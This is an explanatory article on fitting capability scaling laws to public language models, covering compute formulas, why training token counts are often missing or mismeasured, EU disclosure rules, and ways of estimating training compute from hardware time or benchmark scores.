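# Fitting capability scaling laws to public language models when training token counts are missing or unreliable

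## What a capability scaling law is and what it needs

A capability scaling law is a curve fitted to data that relates a language model's test score to the resources used to train it. Developers use these curves to estimate how well a larger model will perform before they pay to train it. Outside forecasters use them to estimate how much scores are likely to rise as spending on training rises.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

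A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts them so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats when it trains on the same text more than once. The training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

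For a dense transformer, the common design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For example, Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives its training data as 2 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

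The quantity that training directly reduces is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and proposed a formula for the final loss:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for training on finite data for a finite time, and it shrinks as D grows. The five constants come from the fit.

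*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 data points read off a published figure, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give a loss of 1.817 + 0.182 + 0.066, or about 2.06. (The constants are specific to Hoffmann and colleagues' data and tokens, so this calculation illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate Llama 2's real loss.) Doubling N lowers the loss by about 0.039, while doubling D lowers it by about 0.015. Either change doubles C, so a forecaster who knows only the compute has less information than one who knows both N and D, although compute is enough for many purposes.

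The re-estimation was needed because Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants made the match to the data worse still. The published formula implied that a model on the scale of their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. They had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their two other methods, and the corrected constants also give about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required some 600,000 training runs. These errors arose even with one team's models and known inputs, so similar errors are a concern when the inputs are guesses.

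*Skaling* (2026) proposes a different loss law that predicts held-out runs more accurately than the Chinchilla form in most of its tests. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that fitting any law in both N and D requires runs that cover a broad set of combinations of N and D, while a law in C alone needs only the best loss at each compute budget.

### From loss to benchmark scores

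Most people outside a training team compare models by their benchmark scores rather than their loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

A score of this kind cannot exceed 100%, and on a test with four options per question a model that guesses at random still gets about 25%. A straight line through scores plotted against compute would sooner or later break both limits. What researchers tend to see instead is a stretch near the guessing level, then a climb, then a flattening as the model runs out of questions to get right. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, has this form. The usual way to fit one is to transform the score p into its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity, and then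 to fit a straight line:

logit(score) = a + b × log10(C)

The slope b is the gain in logits for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose b = 0.8 and a model starts at 30%, which is a logit of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. Ten times the compute raises the logit to −0.05, which is a score of 49%. Another factor of ten gives 68%, and a third gives 83%. Each step adds 0.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, but the gains in percentage points are 19, 19 and 15, and the next would be 9. Doubling the compute would take the model from 30% to 35%.

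Touvron and colleagues, for example, trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, all on 2 trillion tokens, so training compute is proportional to parameter count. The models' MMLU scores are 45.3%, 54.8%, 62.6% and 68.9%. A straight line fitted to the logits of these scores has a slope of about 0.95 per tenfold increase in compute.

That slope depends on how the fit treats guessing. The plain logit puts the bottom of the curve at zero, but guessing on a multiple-choice test scores above zero. One remedy is to rescale the score first, as (score − chance)/(1 − chance). With chance at 25%, the same four Llama 2 scores give a slope of about 1.28. Because rescaling alone changes the slope, slopes from two studies are comparable only if both treat guessing the same way. Another remedy is to build the lower and upper limits into the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) does this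 with a "floored sigmoid", which stays flat until models start to improve on the task and can level off below 100%, as it should if some of the answer keys are wrong.

### Controlled fits

The cleanest way to obtain a scaling law is to train a series of models for the purpose, with one recipe and known inputs. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) was for some years a good standard for such controlled fits. The team trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public datasets. They focused on over-training, which means training a small model on far more tokens than is optimal for its compute budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. They varied the ratio of tokens to parameters from 5 to 640.

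In one study, a scaling law fitted to a handful of small runs predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. Training that model took 300 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. Benchmark error was predicted in two stages, first loss from compute and then average error from loss. On one dataset, this method used a twentieth of the target run's compute to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 17 tasks, to within 0.05% of its actual value.

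Prediction errors were much larger on single tasks than on the average. For the same model, they ranged from 5% on one science test to 26% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The benchmark fit also had so few points that one model could decide the result. When the team left out the largest model, the error on the average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the intermediate step. This team at Apple modelled accuracy directly from the training budget, in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. The design covered 48 compute budgets, five ratios of tokens to parameters and twelve benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they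 found that a formula with two constants was enough:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, rescaled to account for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The curve is S-shaped but not exactly a sigmoid. A second version replaces the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, the loss law without its constant E, so that it can handle different ratios of tokens to parameters.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the compute formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean error over the twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In a separate comparison, the direct formula had a mean relative error of 1.96%, while two versions of the older two-stage method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, even though the two-stage curves could fit the training points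 very closely. They attributed this to errors in the first stage that the second stage amplifies.

The comparison probably does not settle the matter for every use. In one example in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a direct sigmoid of accuracy against training steps had an error of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for a power law in the best single proxy measure. Ceilings are also hard to estimate from models that score well below them. When Krajewski and colleagues let the formula level off below 100%, the fit gave believable limits of 90% to 95% for three benchmarks. It gave 78% and 51% for two others, on which all the fitted models were far from a perfect score, and they judged both limits unlikely to be correct.

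Their results hold for one architecture, one training recipe and a stated data mix. When they retrained a series on C4, a plain web-text dataset, the formula still fitted eight of the benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Models trained with the same C therefore had different capabilities depending on their data. They also measured models straight after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and did not study the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers add before release.

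### Public-model fits

The alternative is to collect models already released by many developers, look up or run their benchmark scores, and fit the curve to those. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 base models (models after pretraining only) from 21 families and training none themselves. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer that share most of a recipe. The main statistical reason for pooling families is that a single one usually has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve.

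Using public models saves a lot of compute. Gadre and colleagues needed about 100 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, to train the models for their loss law and about 1,000 hours for the benchmark law. Meta used 3.3 million A100 hours to train the Llama 2 family, and anyone can now evaluate the three sizes it released. Public models also reach scales that controlled studies do not. The largest run in the Apple study used 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Llama 2 7B, which was itself a small model by 2023 standards.

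A forecaster who uses public models cannot control how they were trained. The evaluation can be the same for every model, but architecture, data, training software and optimiser settings vary between developers, as Gadre and colleagues observe of an earlier public-model study. Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into scores, so a single line through all of them mixes the effect of compute with differences between developers. A controlled fit can estimate how much ten times the compute would raise the score under a given training recipe. A public-model fit estimates how much higher the scores were for models with ten times the compute, among those that developers chose to release. Forecasters often want the second estimate, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what would happen if one developer simply used more compute.

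*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with about 2,000 new ones to estimate what score is attainable with a given compute budget. It fitted a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, rather than to the maximum, because every model family has outliers. The models were post-trained, but the compute figures were for their base models. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives an attainable score of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. On models from the following period, the curve missed its intended 98% coverage by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore improved the predictions, but by less than one might expect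 over the range where the two periods overlapped. Among base models, Zhang and colleagues also found many cases in which a model with more compute scored lower than one with less.

Fitting a capability scaling law requires each model's training compute C, which is calculated from N and D. N is seldom a problem for open models, because anyone can count the parameters in the released file. The file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on, so D is public only if the developer reports it. Many developers don't, and those who do may count different things. Ruan and colleagues could compute C only for the models whose N and D they were able to find. Because C is proportional to the product of N and D, a proportional error in D causes the same proportional error in C. If a dataset lists half the true token count, the model's log10 C is 0.30 too low. With b = 0.8, that corresponds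 to 0.24 logits, or about five percentage points for a model that scores near 30%.

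## What a reported token count measures and why many are missing

Developers use "training tokens" to mean several different quantities. The D needed to calculate C is the total number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer, over every pass and every stage of training. The figure in a model card or press release may be something else, and it often differs from D by enough to matter.

### What "training tokens" can mean

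The size of a dataset and the number of tokens a model processes differ whenever training repeats text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) shows that the 14-billion-parameter model processed about 10 trillion tokens from sources containing only about 3.3 trillion distinct ones. Training used most of the web text about once and a synthetic collection of 290 billion tokens nearly 14 times. Using 3.3 trillion as D would understate Phi-4's compute by a factor of about three.

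For compute, repeats count in full. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that maintains a large database of AI models, multiplies the number of training examples by the number of passes. How much a repeated token adds to capability is a separate question. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, answered it by replacing D in the loss law with an "effective" count:

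D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted at about 15. Four passes over 1 trillion distinct tokens are then equivalent to about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, and more repetition can't raise that above about 16 trillion.

Under this formula repetition can stop helping, but it can never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it does. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes, and the loss rose when repetition was heavy. The simplest version of their law is:

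L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts a repeated token the same as a new one. The fourth is a penalty for overfitting, which means fitting the training text at the expense of text in general. This penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct data. More flexible versions of the law indicate that each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

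On runs with repeated data from one heavily filtered corpus, the new law explained 95% to 99% of the variation in loss, compared with about 63% for the older effective-data approach. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimum is 700 million parameters and ten passes under the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new law. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better).

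How many fresh tokens a repeated token is worth therefore depends on N/U and on training settings. For example, a tenfold increase in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, cut the constant P by about 70%. The penalty for repetition is probably small for large public models, because N/U is about 0.004 for Phi-4 but was 1.4 or more in the comparison above. This assumes that the law holds at much larger scales, which the team could not confirm. It also doesn't cover a small collection repeated many times inside a larger mix, as in Phi-4's case.

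Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Its developer counts 12.5 trillion training tokens and estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the tokenizers it used for comparison. The lower figure is the right one for calculating compute, which depends on how many tokens the model processes, while the higher figure is better for comparing how much text different models were trained on. The gap is at least 20%, or about 0.08 in log10 D.

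Developers increasingly divide pretraining into stages, and a quoted token count may cover only some of them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) clearly reports both stages for a pair of Japanese models. Each model processed about 6.3 trillion tokens of a broad mix and then about 4.2 trillion of a mix with more mathematics and code. Counting only the first stage would miss 40% of the 10.5 trillion total. The report also gives the number of training steps and explains that tokens equal steps times batch size times sequence length. Step counts alone would be misleading because one model took 3 million steps in the first stage and the other took 1.5 million to process the same number of tokens.

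Someone compiling a dataset is more likely to record the wrong token count for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* model page, Moonshot built it by continuing to pretrain the Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for the earlier model, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for that model's pretraining. K2.5 was therefore trained on about 30.5 trillion tokens in total, and an entry of 15 trillion would account for only about half of its pretraining compute.

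A single token count for a whole model family can hide differences between its members. When Meta announced Llama 4 in 2025, it said the overall data mix contained more than 30 trillion tokens. The model card lists about 40 trillion for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick. Both models use 17 billion parameters per token, so recording 30 trillion for each would make their training compute look equal, when Scout's was about 1.8 times Maverick's.

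Fine-tuned models are usually assigned the token count of their base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, most of them produced with its R1 reasoning model. Even at 10,000 tokens per sample, that is 8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion that Meta reports for the Llama models involved. The base model's count is therefore almost exactly right for the fine-tuned models, but they are far better at reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues' attainable-score curves have the same mismatch throughout, because they pair the scores of post-trained models with the compute of their base models.

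Sources also differ on what a fine-tuned model's count should include. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in its main compute figure and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model should report only the data used for the modification. The same model could therefore have a D of 15 trillion tokens in one source and 8 billion in another, with both entries correct under their source's rules.

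### When a correct count still misleads

Some models owe much of their capability to computation that appears in neither their N nor their D. For example, Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning, or removing parameters from, the already trained Llama 3.1 8B. It then used distillation to recover the lost performance, with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets. The model card gives up to 9 trillion training tokens, which with 1.23 billion parameters comes to about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

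Training the 8-billion-parameter parent on about 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, eleven times as much as training the student. If the 8B model had also processed all 9 trillion of the student's tokens to supply targets, at two operations per parameter per token, that would have taken another 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the student's training compute. A public-model fit that uses only the student's N and D will make the student look unusually efficient.

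Synthetic data has a similar effect, though it is harder to quantify. About 40% of the tokens Phi-4 processed were synthetic, and Abdin and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model's teacher. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That figure is correct for Phi-4's own training, but some of the model's score comes from text made possible by a larger model that took more compute to train. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. Adding all of it to Phi-4's would also be wrong, because one teacher can supply many students.

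Mixture-of-experts models raise the question of which N to use. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones that take part in processing a given token, and compute depends on these. The two LLM-jp-4 models show how much this matters, since they trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens:

| Model | N used | Calculated C (FLOP) |
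|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B | 8 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Mixture-of-experts, active parameters | 3 billion | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Mixture-of-experts, total parameters | 32 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 |

Entering total parameters would make the mixture-of-experts model appear to have taken four times as much training compute as the dense one, when it actually took less than half as much. The potential error is larger for the biggest open models. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. Its successor has 2.8 trillion and 104 billion, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. For Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) gives 1.1 trillion and 55 billion. Using total parameters as N would overstate the compute for these models by a factor of 20 to 31.

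Active parameters give the right compute for a mixture-of-experts model but don't fully describe it. *EMO* (2026) includes a baseline model with 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens from the same corpus as the earlier OLMoE. OLMoE also has about 1 billion active parameters, but it has 7 billion in total and trained on 5 trillion tokens. The newer model consistently scored higher with about a fifth of the compute. *EMO* attributes this to architectural changes, such as an expert that processes every token. The larger number of total parameters may also have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

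A pretraining token count leaves out the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Moonshot put Kimi K2 through reinforcement learning with real and simulated environments after its 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. For a model of Kimi K2's size, generating and training on a trillion tokens of attempts would take 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 9% of the pretraining compute. Two models with the same base have the same recorded D, even if one used trillions more tokens in reinforcement learning.

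### What developers disclose

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data size and the compute used in the final training run. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

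The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed their behaviour, because the team also rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, reported training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, although it remained one of the most transparent companies overall.

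Developers who release a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, don't necessarily disclose facts about its training. Wan and colleagues found that two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The second group matters more for public-model fits because it produces the Llama and Qwen families. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The model card does give token counts, however.

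Recent open-weight releases vary widely:

- **Moonshot** gave a precise pretraining count for Kimi K2. The summary table on the Kimi K3 card lists layers, experts, vocabulary size and both parameter counts, but has no entry for training tokens.
- **Alibaba** gave one figure, 36 trillion tokens, for the whole Qwen3 family in its 2025 technical report.
- **OpenAI** described the training data of its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, only as "trillions of tokens". It did publish the hardware time for the larger one, 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which outsiders can use to estimate compute.
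- **Mistral** included a section on training data in the technical documentation for the models it released in late 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique by a European digital-policy group, judged that it fell far short of the detail the EU asks for.
- **Amazon** made Ergo "a fully open-weights model", which settles N but not D.

The clearest accounts among the reports discussed here, those for LLM-jp-4 and Motif 3, come from smaller developers.

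Developers of closed models disclose less. Open Future found that OpenAI and Google each published only a very brief description of training data with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, much as they had for earlier models. The parameter count N is usually missing too, so even a reliable token count would not be enough to calculate training compute C.

Companies have clear reasons to say little about their training data. A data recipe is a trade secret that competitors could copy, and details about sources can help copyright holders sue. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A token count reveals much less than a list of sources, so these reasons explain secrecy about content better than secrecy about token counts. Still, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics.

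### What the EU rules require

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market, known as providers, must publicly summarise their training data, using a template from the European Commission. For text, providers only have to report which of three ranges the amount falls in: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They may choose to give a more precise figure or use another unit.

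The boxes cover data from all stages of training, including fine-tuning. They refer to the data after processing and before training, which seems to mean dataset size, not the number of tokens seen over repeated passes. Even an exact answer might therefore not equal D. The template is more useful for spotting distilled models, because it asks providers to name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data. It does not ask for the proportions of different sources.

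In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 entries in a dataset of these summaries. Six were in the top band and five in the middle one. The top band included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, as well as SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One provider, Bria, wrote in a specific figure of up to 19.2 billion tokens.

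The middle band is close to useless for a forecaster because it spans a factor of 10,000. The top band gives a rough lower limit on training compute when N is known. For example, training SmolLM3-3B must have taken at least about 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, if it went over all the data at least once.

Compliance improved a lot as enforcement approached. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. Five days after enforcement began on 2 August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reported 39. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and criticised Google for covering a whole family of differently trained models in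 one document. Anthropic and Mistral filed separate summaries within a family, and these often showed important differences. Some missing summaries are legal, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Regulators can get much better numbers. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these providers includes a *Model Documentation Form* that lists what a provider should keep on file for the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces these rules) and national authorities. The form also requires the provider to define the unit it counts in, which is optional in the public template.

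| Item | Public summary | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training data | One of three bands | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Total parameters | Nothing | One of eight ranges | Two significant figures |
| Training compute | Nothing | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Training time | Nothing | One of four ranges | Calendar days and hardware days |

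If data and compute were both reported to two significant figures, a forecaster could check one against the other and find many of the errors described above. But the public will see these values only if providers publish them. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter* (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website), providers give this information to the AI Office only when it asks, and officials must keep it confidential. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

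Providers that release a model under a qualifying free and open-source licence must still publish the summary with its three bands, but they don't have to keep the detailed documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Even the AI Office may therefore have no exact token count for many of the smaller open models that forecasters use in public-model fits.

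## Estimating training compute when token counts are undisclosed

A forecaster without a token count can often estimate training compute from other facts, such as how many processors the developer used and for how long. Epoch AI's database is a common source of such estimates. When a developer reports its compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data. If it can't, it uses hardware time, and when it has little other information it uses second-hand reports or benchmark scores. Benchmark-based estimates are a particular problem for anyone fitting a capability scaling law, because both the compute estimate and the capability measure then depend on benchmark scores.

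### Counting operations

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D needs a value for D, but the developer doesn't have to state one outright. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, gives 300,000 training steps with batches of 25,000 tokens, which comes to 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI adds up the arithmetic layer by layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP to run one token through the model. Training on a token takes three times as much, so:

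C ≈ 3 × (3.1 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP

The shortcut 6 × N × D gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP when N is the model's full 213 million parameters. Most of the gap comes from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables, which need no multiplication. These tables are a much smaller share of N in a large modern model, so the shortcut is more accurate there.

### Hardware time

A developer that keeps quiet about data may still report how long it trained and on what. The estimate is then:

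C = processor time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the processors' peak speed that a real training run achieves. Waiting for memory and for the network keeps it to about 30% to 50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model for which OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days on V100 processors. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100 has a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation:

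2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22.

Llama 2 is a useful check because Meta published both the token count and the hardware time. The four models have 124 billion parameters in total and each was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training the family took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used 3.3 million A100 hours, which at the peak rate of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilisation was therefore about 40%, in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

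This method is needed for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which has no exact published token count. Its training took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would give 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the H100's peak speed of about 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Utilisation of 30% to 50% gives 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In a more recent analysis of company spending, Epoch AI assumed only 15% to 35% for pretraining, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the processors spend much of their time generating text. The lower pretraining range gives 1.1 to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss, and less if some of the hours were used for reinforcement learning. Even though the hardware time is exact, the 1.1 and 3.7 × 10^24 estimates differ by a factor of more than three.

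### How large the errors can be

For some models even the hardware is a matter of report. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 rests on second-hand accounts of which processors OpenAI used and for how long. To mark such differences, it gives each entry one of three labels, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | 90% interval | Interval around a recorded 10^24 FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
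| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 | Developer reports the details, or only utilisation is a guess |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^23 to 10^25 | MedBERT: a week on one V100, number format unknown |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 |

For MedBERT, a medical language model, the unknown number format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

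Each entry has one confidence label for compute, parameters and dataset size, and the most uncertain of the three determines it. A forecaster who drops every Speculative entry may therefore lose some models whose compute is well established. But keeping them all can bias the fit, because random errors in recorded compute tend to pull a fitted slope towards zero. If the slope is 0.8 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold error in compute is equivalent to the difference between scoring 50% and scoring 69%.

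### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When architecture, data and hardware are all obscure, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from how well the model performs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid of score against compute.
3. Read each curve in reverse, to find the compute at which it reaches the unknown model's score.
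4. Combine the benchmarks, and repeat the exercise with some scores left out to see whether the answer is stable.
5. Adjust the result in the light of anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

Suppose the curve for one benchmark is:

logit(score) = 0.8 × (log10 C − 24)

A model with undisclosed compute scores 70%, which is a logit of 0.847. Dividing by 0.8 and adding 24 gives a log10 C of 25.06, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But this is the compute that a typical model in the calibration set would have needed for that score. If the developer had a better recipe that needed only a sixth as much, the true value is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

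Using more benchmarks averages out luck on particular tests but doesn't solve this problem, because a more efficient model is likely to do better on most of them. The separate estimates will then be similar and all too high. The check in step 4 has the same weakness because it compares scores only with other scores, not with the model's real compute. Epoch AI addresses this by calibrating on models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it calibrated only on models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. This helps, but it requires judging the unknown model's efficiency without knowing its compute.

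The estimates are also more sensitive to small changes in score near the top of the scale. On the curve above, raising the score from 50% to 52% raises the estimate from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Raising it from 90% to 92% about doubles the estimate, from 5.6 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. A few wrong answer keys or a different prompt could easily move a score by two points.

### Why imputed compute cannot be used to test the curve

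Imputation means filling a missing value with an estimate. An imputed compute figure is better than none for many purposes, but it is no use for fitting scores against compute, because the estimate is the compute at which an already fitted curve reaches the model's score. If a forecaster adds this point to the data and fits again, the point falls exactly on the old curve and the new fit returns the same curve.

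The six-times-efficient model above scored 14 points higher than the 56% the curve predicts at its true compute of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If its compute is recorded as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its score is about what the curve predicts, which hides its efficiency.

Imputation can hide changes in the shape of the curve in the same way, which is a more serious problem for forecasting. Suppose that above 10^25 FLOP the true slope halves to 0.4 logits per tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then score 77%. The old curve reaches 77% at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecaster would record that figure as the model's compute and miss the slowdown. Closed frontier models are the most likely to need imputation, and a slowdown would also show up in them first.

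Imputed points also make the fit look more certain. If a forecaster has 20 models with known compute and adds 20 imputed ones spread over the same range, the total squared error stays the same while the number of points doubles. The standard error of the slope falls by about half, although the forecaster has no new information. Imputing from one set of benchmarks and fitting to another reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

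Epoch AI instructs users to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores when analyzing how benchmarks relate to compute. Users can filter its database by the "Training compute estimation method" field to remove them. Anyone who downloads the compute column without checking that field may end up testing a scaling law partly on values that already assume a relationship between compute and benchmark scores.

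Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in estimated compute. That slope applies only above 10^24 FLOP, because below it most models scored near the guessing level, and some did worse because they misinterpreted the question format. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. These figures are now old, and even then they left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Denain also noted that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones with the same compute, so imputing the newer models' compute from the older models' scores would have overestimated it.

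### Inferring parameter counts from price and speed

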